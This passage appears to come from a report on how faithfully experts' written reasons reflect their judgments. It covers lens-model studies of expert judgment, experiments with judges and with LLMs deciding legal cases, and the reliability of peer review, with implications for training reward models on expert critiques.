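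Yet in their own analysis of the whole group, a model with heart rate, breathing rate and consciousness level predicted the judgments of the written cases just as well as a model that also included temperature and blood pressure. If feverish patients also tended to have fast hearts, a nurse who looked only at heart rate would appear to use temperature too. The first analysis might therefore contradict a nurse who said that she ignored temperature, even if the group analysis supported her.

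The judgments also changed when the participants saw the same cases on a patient simulator, a mannequin with a bedside monitor. Experienced nurses gave breathing rate substantially more weight on the simulator than on paper. Inventing cases with uncorrelated cues solves the statistical problem, but experts may judge such cases differently from those they see at work.

Even with good data, a fixed set of weights can't describe someone who swaps one cue for another. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give this as a limitation of the whole method. A physician might check the medication list in one letter and, when the next letter has none, get the same information from the account of the hospital stay. A linear model would average the two habits. Correlated cues are less of a problem for Dhami's conclusions, since she found few correlations among the cues presented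 in court. Randomised experiments avoid the problem by changing one cue at a time, and researchers have run some with judges.

### What the linear model misses

Karelaia and Hogarth combined results from 78 papers, covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. In each task, researchers could check the judgments against an outcome, such as whether a patient recovered. This makes it possible to fit two models to the same cues, one that predicts the judgments and one that predicts the outcome. The psychologist Egon Brunswik had compared the cues to a lens through which a judge sees the outcome, and an equation from 1964 relates the two models:

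r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

- r_a, called achievement, is the correlation between the judgments and the outcome.
- R_e measures how well a linear model of the cues predicts the outcome. It is low when the outcome depends on luck or on things that are not among the cues.
- R_s measures how well a linear model of the cues predicts the judgments. Researchers usually call it consistency, although a judge who combines cues in a consistent but non-linear way also has a lower R_s.
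- G is the correlation between the two models' predictions. It is high when the judge weighs the cues much as the outcome does.
- C is the correlation between the two models' errors.

C is the important term for tacit knowledge. Suppose the physician senses that a letter gives a wrong impression of how ill the patient was, which nobody has listed as a cue. She will rate the letter lower than the model of her judgments predicts. If family doctors who receive such letters do make more mistakes, the outcome will also be worse than the model of outcomes predicts, and C will be positive. If she departs from her model only because she is tired or careless, C will be close to zero.

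A positive C doesn't prove that the knowledge is tacit, because C also reflects sensible combinations of cues, which an expert may be able to explain as readily as Broker A did.

### Models that predict better than the judge

The product G·R_e is the accuracy of the judge's own linear model, which is the accuracy she would achieve if she applied her average weights to every case. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data this averages 0.64, while the judges themselves average 0.55. A linear model of a judge can therefore predict outcomes better than the judge does, because it applies her weights consistently. But the table shows that this advantage almost disappears for experts.

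| Average over tasks | Novices (200 tasks) | Experts (27 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement, r_a | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Matching of weights, G | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Predictability of the outcome, R_e | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Consistency, R_s | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Correlation of errors, C | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy of the judge's model, G·R_e | 0.67 | 0.51 |

The lower achievement of the experts doesn't mean that they were worse judges, since they worked on different and less predictable tasks.

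Putting the experts' averages into the equation gives a rough idea of where their accuracy comes from:

0.68 × 0.74 × 0.83 + 0.17 × 0.67 × 0.56 ≈ 0.42 + 0.06 = 0.48

If judges were perfectly consistent, the first part would be 0.50. Experts therefore lose about 0.08 by departing from their own average weights, and regain about 0.06 because some of those departures are right. Novices lose 0.14 and regain only 0.01.

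Part of this difference comes from the tasks. In many laboratory studies, experimenters generated the outcomes from the listed cues, so no other information could have helped the judges. Many of those studies did not report C, and Karelaia and Hogarth set it to zero. C was also higher when judges had to find the cues themselves (0.13) than when experimenters supplied them (0.03). Karelaia and Hogarth take this as a sign that the judges were using information the researchers had left out. Experts who read whole letters also have to find the cues themselves, so they may be doing the same.

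The reported accuracy of the judges' models is probably also a little too high, because the researchers usually fitted and tested each model on the same cases. Karelaia and Hogarth note that a proper test needs new cases. For experts, even a small correction could remove the model's advantage over the judge.

### Skill, habit and noise

An R_s of 0.83 means that the linear model explains 69% of the variance in the experts' judgments and misses 31%. How much of this remainder is skill depends on how much of the outcome's own unexplained variation anyone could have foreseen. If q is the foreseeable share, then the share of the expert's remainder that tracks it is

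C² / q

With C at 0.17, this share is 3% if all of the variation was foreseeable and 29% if nine-tenths of it was luck (q = 0.1). So unless the outcomes depended heavily on luck, most of what a linear model misses in an expert's judgments is not skill at predicting those outcomes.

The rest may include consistent habits as well as noise. For example, the physician may mark down every letter that contains a stock phrase she dislikes, even though the phrase has never harmed a patient. This habit adds nothing to C, but a company training a reward model to predict her verdicts would want to capture it, and she may never mention it in her critiques.

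Having an expert rate the same letters twice would separate her habits from noise. If her two sets of ratings correlate at 0.85, about 15% of the variance is noise. If a linear model of her ratings explains 69%, the remaining 16% comes from things she does consistently but the model misses. That 16% would be too high if she remembered her earlier ratings. It is also an upper limit on the part she can't put into words, because she could probably explain some of it if someone showed her the letters on which she and the model disagreed most.

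### From listed cues to whole texts

A reward model trained on one physician's comparisons of letters is also a fitted model of her judgments, but researchers don't have to list the cues in advance. The model could learn to respond to a stock phrase, or to wording that gives a wrong impression of the patient. It has no table of cue weights to compare with her stated reasons, so a researcher would have to edit the letters and see how the score changes.

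A reward model trained on one physician's verdicts could also help measure how much her critiques leave out. Researchers would turn every reason in her critiques into a cue, fit a linear model to those cues, and compare how well it and the reward model predict her verdicts on new letters. If the reward model predicted much better, her verdicts would depend on something her critiques don't mention, or on the way she combines the reasons she gives. Adding combinations of cues to the linear model would help distinguish these two explanations. The main obstacle is getting enough data. Participants in the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth combined made an average of 88 judgments each, which is enough to estimate a few weights but far too few to train a reward model from scratch. Researchers would probably have to start with a model trained on many physicians' verdicts and adjust it to one physician.

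A developer who has reliable weights could also use them for teaching. Karelaia and Hogarth found that people's judgments improved more when experimenters told them how the cues were related to the outcome. They found no evidence that telling people only the outcomes, or showing them their own weights, helped. This is encouraging for critiques, which also tell a learner what matters. But the experimenters had worked out the true relations from data, while an expert who writes a critique may be wrong about them.

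## Experiments with judges and the use of judicial opinions

Judicial opinions are probably the largest public collection of experts' written reasons for their judgments. An appeal court's opinion is also close to a critique, because it explains what another court got right or wrong. Lawyers have disagreed for about a century over whether opinions reveal what decides cases. In the past decade, researchers have tested this by giving real judges different versions of the same case.

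### What an opinion is for

In *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929), Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, described how he decided difficult cases. He went through all the material, brooded over it and waited for a hunch about which side should win. He worked out the legal reasoning afterwards, when he wrote the opinion. Jerome Frank, a lawyer who later became a judge, argued in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930) that judges, like other people, usually start from a conclusion and look for premises to support it.

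The law professor Karl Llewellyn argued that precedents don't prevent this. In *The Bramble Bush* (1930), he described two accepted ways of reading an earlier case. A judge who dislikes the case can confine it to its particular facts, while one who likes it can treat the earlier court's broad statements as rules. Hutcheson, Frank and Llewellyn became known as legal realists.

Defenders of judicial opinions usually reply that an opinion is meant to justify a decision, not to report what caused it. Richard Wasserstrom, in *The Judicial Decision* (1961), distinguishes how a judge reaches a decision from how she justifies it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, but other chemists will judge it by the evidence. Similarly, the losing party needs to know that the law supports the result, whatever went through the judge's mind. Defenders add that having to justify a decision limits what a judge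 can decide. American judges say an opinion "won't write" when a judge tries to justify the result she favours, fails and changes her mind.

The realists and their critics are mostly talking about different properties of opinions. The realists doubt that opinions are faithful and complete, while their critics want opinions to be correct about the law and the facts, and helpful to the people who rely on them. An opinion can be correct even if the judge started with a hunch. But the claim that having to justify decisions limits judges is also a claim about what causes their decisions. If it is true, changing the law should sometimes change the decision, which an experiment can test.

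### A war crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal. Later papers count 31 judges. The invented briefs focused on one legal question that was easy to understand. The researchers varied two things, and each judge saw one of the four combinations:

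- A weak precedent either supported the lower court's decision or went against it.
- The defendant had either sympathetic or unsympathetic characteristics, which were irrelevant in law.

The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted in a survey that it would have the stronger effect. The rates at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy. Spamann and Klöhn report that none of the judges mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

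These reasons were clearly incomplete. If the true difference is 45 points, at least 45% of such judges would have decided the other way had they seen the other defendant, and a reader couldn't tell this from their reasons. The other judges may have given complete reasons but, as in the job application study, the experiment can't show which judges these were. The experiment was also small, with about 16 judges per defendant. A difference of 45 points is therefore only about seven judges, and the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

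It is less certain that the reasons were unfaithful. An experiment of this size would usually miss an effect of 20 points, so the precedent may have influenced some of the judges who cited it. Every version also raised the same policy considerations, so the experiment can't show whether they influenced the judges.

*Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) reports a larger experiment with 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the US. The judges decided an international criminal appeal and set a prison sentence. This time the precedent went against the defendant, favoured him or strongly favoured him. The researchers again varied how sympathetic he was. They also gave the judges a short, medium or long sentence as a reference point.

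The precedent had a barely detectable effect. Spamann and colleagues estimate that this effect was smaller than those of the defendant's characteristics and the reference sentence, and their data rule out a much larger effect. The small number of judges in the first experiment therefore probably doesn't explain why precedent seemed to matter so little. However, the precedent came from the same court, and judges might treat a ruling from a higher court quite differently.

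### Reasons that judges may not give

Chinese judges are not allowed to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and in surveys most said that precedent played at most a marginal role in their decisions. *Precedents and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2021) found that a precedent nevertheless seemed to influence judges significantly. The judges spent more time reading earlier cases than statutes and typically opened the cases first, but rarely mentioned them in their reasons.

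The American judges discussed a precedent that had no detectable effect on their decisions, while the Chinese judges did not mention one that apparently affected theirs. In both countries, the judges gave the kinds of reasons that their legal system accepts. A company's annotation form could likewise lead experts to give the kinds of reasons it lists.

The Chinese result is also a reason not to read too much into any one of these experiments, since the seven-country study included Chinese judges and barely detected an effect of precedent overall.

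Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, studied how Chinese judges justify their decisions after being improperly influenced. The judges used a range of legal techniques, so a developer could not filter out such opinions by looking for one suspicious type of argument. English magistrates' accounts of their bail decisions also differed from what had actually influenced them, but that evidence is observational, so other differences between cases could have misled the researchers.

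### A traffic accident with no sympathy effect

Judges' sympathy for a party doesn't always affect their decisions. *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied in a car accident case. It varied where the accident happened, which party was more sympathetic, and which state's court was hearing the case.

*OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French article about a later test of the same case, explains that a Wyoming court had to apply a fixed rule, the law of the state where the accident happened, while a South Dakota court had to use a more flexible standard and apply the law of the state most closely connected with the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both parties lived.

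The researchers found no evidence of a sympathy effect, and at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges or that the fixed rule constrained them more than the standard. The judges reached the result the researchers considered legally correct only slightly more than half the time, which is close to chance.

A defendant accused of war crimes may arouse stronger feelings than a driver, or the 45-point difference in the first experiment may have been partly due to chance. Other evidence suggests that sympathy affects rulings in at least some cases. Rachlinski and Wistrich reviewed many experiments and field studies and concluded that judges rule more favourably towards sympathetic litigants, although they also consider judges excellent decision makers on the whole. Still, a developer can't fill in what opinions leave out by assuming that sympathy influenced every decision in the same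 way.

Some of the judges in the accident case may have misunderstood the law. If they gave that misreading as their reason, they reported their reasoning faithfully but got the law wrong, which is the opposite of what the realists complained about.

### Writing the reasons first

Judges usually write their reasons after reaching at least a provisional decision. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested the reverse order with serving Chinese judges. Some of the judges read material intended to make them dislike the defendant. Those who had to write their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected by it than those who decided without writing reasons first.

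Making judges wait and think had a similar effect, so the benefit may have come from the extra time. Liu found that delegating the writing, as American judges often do with their law clerks, reinforced judges' biases. A company divides the work similarly when it has an expert choose between two answers and a language model write the reason, and the expert might judge less carefully as a result.

Liu's result and the jam experiment's may seem to conflict because they concern different kinds of influence. Judges are legally required to ignore their dislike of a defendant. In the jam experiment, however, tasters who wrote reasons first agreed less with trained tasters, apparently because writing disrupted preferences that were useful but hard to explain. If writing weakens whatever people can't defend in words, it should improve judgments influenced by prejudice but harm those that rely on tacit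 knowledge.

Writing first could also make reasons more faithful. If it reduces the influence of a judge's dislike of a defendant, she has less to leave out of her opinion. But it would do this by changing the decisions, so it would be a poor way to record how an expert normally judges.

Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*, point out that earlier studies focused on biases and neglected "hard cases", in which following the rule seems unfair. They designed four preregistered experiments to test whether giving reasons affects people's willingness to depart from the rule in such cases, and how it changes the influence of one such departure on a later case where rule and fairness agree. This matters for expert critiques because an experienced physician may sometimes be right to prefer a letter that breaks the hospital's usual rules. If having to explain her choice led her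 to pick the conventional letter instead, the company would lose the judgment it hired her for.

### Students and GPT-4o

In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), Spamann and Klöhn compare the federal judges in the war crimes case with 91 students from elite US law schools. The students' decisions were strongly associated with the precedent but not with sympathy, the reverse of the judges' pattern. The two groups also read the documents differently and wrote different reasons. A company that hires trainees because they cost less than experts may therefore get different verdicts and explanations.

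Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Its decisions, like the students', were strongly affected by the precedent but not by sympathy. Posner and Saran also tried to make it decide more like the judges. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Anthropic's Claude wrote and Posner and Saran lightly edited, describes some of the prompts. For example, they asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. Its answers sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

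The summary suggests that this tendency is "deeply embedded in its architecture", which the experiment can't establish. Posner and Saran changed only the prompts. Training the model on judges' actual decisions might have changed its behaviour without changing its architecture.

GPT-4o dismissed the sympathetic facts in its stated reasons, and those facts had no detectable influence on its decisions. In this one respect, its reasons were more faithful than the judges'.

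### GPT-5 and the accident case

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran then tested newer models on the accident case. The Czech trade magazine Computertrends reports in *AI jako soudce* how often each model followed the law, by Klerman and Spamann's definition.

| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
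| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favored the more sympathetic party, so in this case they differed in how consistently they applied the law. Comparing 61 judges with many runs of GPT-5 is also a little misleading, because asking one model repeatedly is more like asking one judge repeatedly than asking many different judges.

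Posner and Saran argue that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because people can depart from a rule when it would lead to a bad result. Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, quotes with amusement their argument that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals because it decided much as students do. That argument assumes that judges are better than students wherever the two differ. Judges can also learn bad habits from experience, and a 45-point difference based on legally irrelevant characteristics could be one of them.

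The accident case doesn't settle this either. If the judges had departed from the law out of mercy, the more sympathetic party should have benefited, and there was no evidence of that. But Posner and Saran point out that a flexible standard gives judges some discretion, so some departures may not have been mistakes.

### Did the models learn only the stated reasons?

In an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that models learn the "official story" of law because they are trained on the formal reasoning in opinions and have no access to the motives and institutional pressures behind the decisions. On this view, a model ignores the defendant's character because judges never give it as a reason in the opinions the model was trained on.

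The war crimes results fit this explanation well, but opinions also state who won. If sympathetic defendants win more often, a model could learn the pattern from the facts and verdicts even if no judge admits to it, much as a reward model can learn from comparisons alone. But the facts would have to include what made the defendant sympathetic. The judge usually writes the statement of facts too and may leave out whatever seems legally irrelevant, so this influence on the decision could be missing from both the reasons and the facts.

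The accident results suggest that training on opinions can't be the whole explanation. All seven models had presumably seen a lot of legal writing, yet they scored from 50% to 100%. The four trained to reason at length before answering scored 79% or more, and the other three scored 75% or less. At least part of the difference therefore seems to come from skill at working through a legal rule, which a model could learn from mathematics or programming as well as from opinions.

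Several other explanations are possible:

- The models may have learned from textbooks and model exam answers, which teach students to set sympathy aside.
- Developers train chatbots to be impartial and to follow instructions, so a model asked to apply the law may do exactly that.
- The original experiments were published before these models were released, and the models may have seen descriptions of them.

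To test Posner's explanation, researchers could train one copy of a model on the facts and verdicts of past cases, and a second copy on the same material plus the judges' reasons. The facts would have to come from the parties' briefs or the trial record, so that the deciding judge had not selected them. If only the first copy became sensitive to the defendant's character, that would be good evidence that learning to give the official reasons had made the second copy less like a real judge.

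Many people would prefer the second copy. Opinions that omit an improper influence are incomplete, but they may be better than candid accounts for training an impartial model. The omission is a serious problem only for a developer who wants to predict what judges will do, or who believes that judges' unstated reasons are good.

### Which facts support a ruling?

Lawyers often disagree about which facts matter, even when they aren't explaining their own rulings. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) asked two specialists in human rights law to read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each article of the European Convention on Human Rights that the applicant said had been violated, the specialists predicted the court's decision and highlighted the words that supported their prediction. They did this for 76 pairs of a case and an article.

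In earlier collections, experts were asked to highlight passages that supported a violation the court had already found, so an expert who disagreed with the court had to justify its verdict anyway. Asking for the expert's own prediction avoids this, although it doesn't test whether the highlighted passages led to the prediction.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The average over the 76 pairs was 0.24, and the highest was only 0.56. The facts of a case averaged 2,764 words. One specialist highlighted an average of 485 of these words, and the other 373. At those lengths, a kappa of 0.24 means that each specialist highlighted roughly a third of the words that the other had highlighted.

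Much of the disagreement seems to have come from how the researchers set the task. Applicants often make a main complaint and some secondary ones, and the specialists weren't told which was which. Kappa averaged 0.09 for complaints missing from the court's database, which tends to list only the main ones, and 0.28 for the rest. It was also low, at 0.15, for Article 6, the right to a fair trial, which has many parts. The specialists said they needed to know which part the applicant was relying on. Better instructions might therefore make their highlights agree more without drawing out any tacit knowledge.

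Xu and colleagues report, to their surprise, that the specialists agreed more about which words were relevant when they predicted different outcomes. They suggest that two lawyers may select the same facts but interpret them differently. That is plausible, but the paper gives two contradictory descriptions of how this variable was coded, and under one of them the result is reversed. Either way, the highlighted words don't show how a lawyer interpreted a fact, and the researchers recommend collecting written reasons as well.

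They also tested whether models trained to predict the court's decisions relied on the words the specialists had highlighted. The models were small and based on BERT, a language model from 2018. Their agreement with either specialist, measured by kappa, was between 0.09 and 0.12. Giving a model the text of the relevant article raised its average accuracy score from about 75% to 80%, but hardly changed its agreement with the specialists. The researchers conclude that the models may be right for the wrong reasons. That is possible, but the specialists' kappa with each other was only 0.24, which is a fairer standard for the models than perfect agreement. A model that reached 0.24 would still disagree with each specialist about most of the words.

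## Repeated peer review and collections of reviews

Scientists who review papers and grant proposals write far more critiques than any AI company could afford to buy, and some conferences publish them. Conferences and researchers have occasionally had a second group of reviewers judge the same work without seeing the first group's verdict, which shows how much a verdict depends on who reviews the work.

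### The same paper before two committees

NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has twice had two independent committees review the same submissions. In 2014 its program chairs did this for about 10% of submissions, an experiment they revisit in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger repeat from 2021, in which the committees didn't know that another committee was judging the same paper. In both years a committee usually had at least three reviewers and an area chair, who weighed their reviews.

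| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The last two rows are calculated from the counts. In 2021 the committees accepted an average of 22.7% of the papers. Two committees that each accepted that share at random would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of them. The real committees disagreed on 23.0%. Kappa is the proportion of the chance disagreement that they avoided, or 1 − 23.0/35.1 = 0.34.

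The 2021 result slightly overstates agreement, because authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after the first reviews and the experiment counts these as agreement. Without these papers, the committees' disagreement rate is 26.6% and kappa is 0.31.

About half of the papers that one committee accepted in 2021 (50.6%) were rejected by the other, compared with the 77% expected if decisions were random. The committees agreed even less about the best papers. One picked 29 for talks or special mention and the other picked 25, but only three were on both lists.

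Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked what had happened. In 48% of the answers, the area chair said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45%, the area chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. So the committees disagreed partly because they noticed different things and partly because they judged the same facts differently.

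### How much averaging helps

Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies of agreement between individual reviewers, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average kappa was 0.17. For studies that used scores, they report the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is

ICC = variance between manuscripts / total variance of the scores

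The average ICC across studies was 0.34, where 0 means that two reviewers of the same manuscript agree no more than reviewers of different manuscripts do, and 1 means that they always give the same score. This average may be too high, because larger studies found less agreement, which suggests that small studies were more likely to be published if they found high agreement.

Some researchers dispute that kappa is the right measure. If two reviewers each reject 90 papers out of 100, they will agree on about 82 by chance, so agreeing on 84 gives a kappa of only 0.11. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* argues that other statistics show peer review to be more reliable than its reputation suggests. But agreement that reviewers could reach just by rejecting nearly everything does little to help a developer learn which papers are good.

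If reviewers' errors are independent, averaging the scores of k reviewers raises the reliability to

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

If a single reviewer's ratings have an ICC of 0.34, the average of three reviewers' ratings has a reliability of 0.61, and the average of ten has a reliability of 0.84. This gain is the argument for buying several cheap judgments of each piece of work.

The NeurIPS data suggest that averaging helps less than this. Cortes and Lawrence corrected the 2014 scores for reviewers who are generous or harsh in general, then divided the remaining variance into a part that a paper's reviewers share (1.28) and a part particular to each reviewer (1.27). They conclude that about half of a reviewer's score is subjective. If so, the average scores of two committees with three reviewers each should correlate at 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55.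 Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with their model, but they compare it with 0.50, the model's prediction for two single reviewers.

The gap may exist partly because reviewers on the same committee discuss the paper and move their scores closer together, so some of their agreement is specific to that committee. In 2021, the correlation between the two committees was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 afterwards, so discussion barely increased agreement between committees.

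### Reviews of grant proposals

An experiment with real US National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposals shows the same effect of discussion more clearly. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) describe four panels that met to review overlapping sets of these proposals. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

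| Scores compared | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Individual reviewers, before discussion | 0.08 |
| Reviewers on the same panel, after discussion | 0.67 |
| Different panels, after discussion | −0.05 |

The panels spent part of their discussion on what the numbers meant, such as whether a proposal with a certain weakness could still get a 2. Each panel seems to have settled on its own answer. Likewise, if a company lets its experts confer before they record their verdicts, they could agree more with each other without reaching judgments that another group would repeat.

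Pier and colleagues (2018) found no agreement among 43 reviewers in either their scores or their written critiques of 25 proposals. Pier said in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that each reviewer was consistent, but that different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses. A critique may therefore help predict its own author's score but be much less useful for predicting other reviewers' scores.

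The finding of no agreement at all is probably too pessimistic about grant review in general, because NIH had eventually funded all the proposals. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee show in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity* that looking only at the best proposals can lower measured agreement. Suppose the variance between proposals is 4 and the variance from everything else is 6, so the ICC is 0.4. If researchers keep only the best proposals, the variance between them may fall to 0.5, which would lower the ICC to 0.08 even though the reviewers are as good as before. In another funder's data on 72 applications, Erosheva and colleagues estimated an ICC of 0.37 or 0.43 for the full set, depending on the method, and values near zero for some small groups of top applications.

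Developers often face the same problem. Experts who agree about which answers are terrible may still disagree about two good answers from a strong language model.

Hiring more specialised reviewers may not reduce disagreement. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a proposal deserved funding for 81–82% of the weaker proposals but only 33–35% of the best ones, and pairs with more expertise agreed no more often. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found mostly small associations between agreement and factors such as reviewers' expertise, experience and similarity to one another.

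The wording of critiques seems to vary even more than the scores. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, used data from 412 scientists who had each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals. They estimate that the overall score would need 12 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5. They also counted words in nine categories, including praise such as "outstanding" and criticism such as "questionable", and these counts would need at least 86 reviewers to reach the same reliability. Reviewers tended to use similar language for different proposals, so a model that imitates individual critiques may learn a reviewer's style more easily than the qualities of the work.

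Word counts are a crude measure, as Forscher and colleagues acknowledge. Two reviewers can make the same point in different words, as when one calls a sample "questionable" and another writes that 12 mice are too few. Matching critiques point by point, as the recent reward-model studies do, would be a fairer test.

### How many errors reviewers find

Agreement among reviewers can't show whether a criticism is right or what they all missed. Researchers can measure what reviewers miss by planting errors in a paper and counting how many the reviewers mention.

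In a 1998 study at the *British Medical Journal* (*BMJ*), Fiona Godlee and colleagues put eight weaknesses into a paper. The 221 reviewers who responded noticed an average of two, and 16% noticed none. Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) ran a larger study with *BMJ* reviewers, planting nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about academic publishing, between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper and found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the real deficiencies in reports of randomised trials.

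The studies show that a reviewer's silence about part of a paper is weak evidence that the part is sound. This is a problem for any training method that treats unmentioned features as acceptable. As with the errors that translators missed, the silence doesn't mean that the reviewers' stated reasons were incomplete. The studies also don't show how many of the reviewers' other complaints were false.

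More reviewers should find more errors, but how many more depends on whether they all miss the same ones. Suppose each reviewer has a 29% chance of finding each of nine planted errors. One reviewer would find 2.6 errors on average, and ten would together find 8.7. If instead four of the errors are easy, with a 60% chance, and five are hard, with a 4% chance, one reviewer would still find 2.6 on average, but ten would find only 5.7. A company could tell which case it is in by recording how often its experts find each planted error, and then spend its money on specialists for the ones that nearly everyone misses.

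Asking reviewers specific questions doesn't guarantee agreement either. *Structured peer review* describes a trial at 23 Elsevier journals, in which reviewers of 107 manuscripts at least partly agreed in 72% of cases about a paper's flow and structure, but in only 52% about whether the statistics were appropriate and well reported. This suggests that reviewers found it harder to agree about the statistics, where an error would matter most. The percentages are not corrected for chance, so they can't be compared with kappa.

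### From criteria to a verdict

Many review forms ask for scores on criteria such as novelty and soundness, then for an overall score. Reviewers may agree on a paper's score for each criterion and still give it different overall scores, because one cares more about novelty and another about thorough experiments. The philosopher Carole Lee, one of the three who replied to Pier's study, called this *commensuration bias* in 2015.

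Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, propose learning how the community as a whole turns criteria into verdicts. If x stands for the criterion scores in a review and y for its overall score, they look for a function f that minimises

Σ |y − f(x)|

over all the reviews. The function must never give a lower overall score when the criterion scores go up. Organisers can then replace each reviewer's overall score with f(x), which keeps the reviewer's opinion of the paper's novelty but uses the community's view of how much novelty should count.

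They minimise absolute differences because of how a group ought to combine opinions. *No Agreement Without Loss* (2022) sets out the three conditions behind this choice:

- If all reviewers give a paper the same overall score, f should give that score too.
- If one paper's overall scores are better than another's throughout, f should not rank it lower.
- No reviewer should gain by misreporting a score.

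The third condition is easiest to see when five reviewers give a paper identical criterion scores but overall scores of 8, 8, 7, 7 and 2. Minimising absolute differences gives the median, 7, while minimising squared differences gives the mean, 6.4. The reviewer who gave the 2 could lower the mean by giving a 1 instead, but the median would stay at 7.

The method resembles the statistical models of individual experts, but it models a whole community. It raises the same question about faithfulness. Criterion scores may predict the overall score because the reviewer based the overall score on them, or because the reviewer chose the overall score first and filled in the criteria to match.

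*An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* suggests that the second happens to some extent. Reviewers scored summaries of a proposal in which the researchers had weakened the approach, the investigator's record or both. The descriptions of significance, innovation and environment stayed the same, but their scores seem to have fallen too. A low innovation score caused by a weak approach is unfaithful, like the students' dislike of a cold teacher's accent. A model trained on these scores could learn to call a proposal unoriginal because its methods are poor.

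The fit between criterion scores and verdicts can be close. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) applied the method of Noothigattu and colleagues to people's ratings of reviews, and the learned function missed the overall ratings by an average of 0.46 points. But this result can't show whether the criterion scores or the verdicts came first. Researchers could test this by having one group give only criterion scores and another only verdicts on the same papers, then checking how well the first group's scores predict the second group's verdicts.

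### Noise, taste and shared habits

Some researchers think reviewers should disagree. Bornmann and colleagues quote John Bailar's view that too much agreement is a sign that reviewers lack diversity, and Liv Langfeldt's view that disagreement may mean a panel represents a wide range of opinions about what is valuable. An editor who pairs a statistician with a heart disease specialist wants them to notice different things. On this view, a low ICC is partly a sign that the reviewers were chosen well.

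This is persuasive when reviewers differ in expertise or values, but some disagreement comes from individual reviewers being inconsistent. In the simulated grant reviews, people scored the same material again two weeks later, when their preferences had presumably changed little, and agreed only moderately with their own earlier scores.

Training on many reviews averages out a reviewer's momentary inconsistency, but it doesn't remove differences of taste in the same way, because a model that learns from everyone's scores together learns a compromise that may match no reviewer's standards. If 60% of reviewers put novelty first and 40% put experiments first, the training data should identify who wrote each review. Otherwise, the developer has to decide whose taste to teach.

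Habits that most reviewers share are more dangerous, because they don't average out and they raise agreement. Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers agreed most on the quality of the investigator, perhaps because they can simply count publications and earlier grants. They point out that this shortcut can be reliable without being valid. Cortes and Lawrence make the same point with an imaginary conference whose committees would agree perfectly because they accept papers based on the length of their reference lists.

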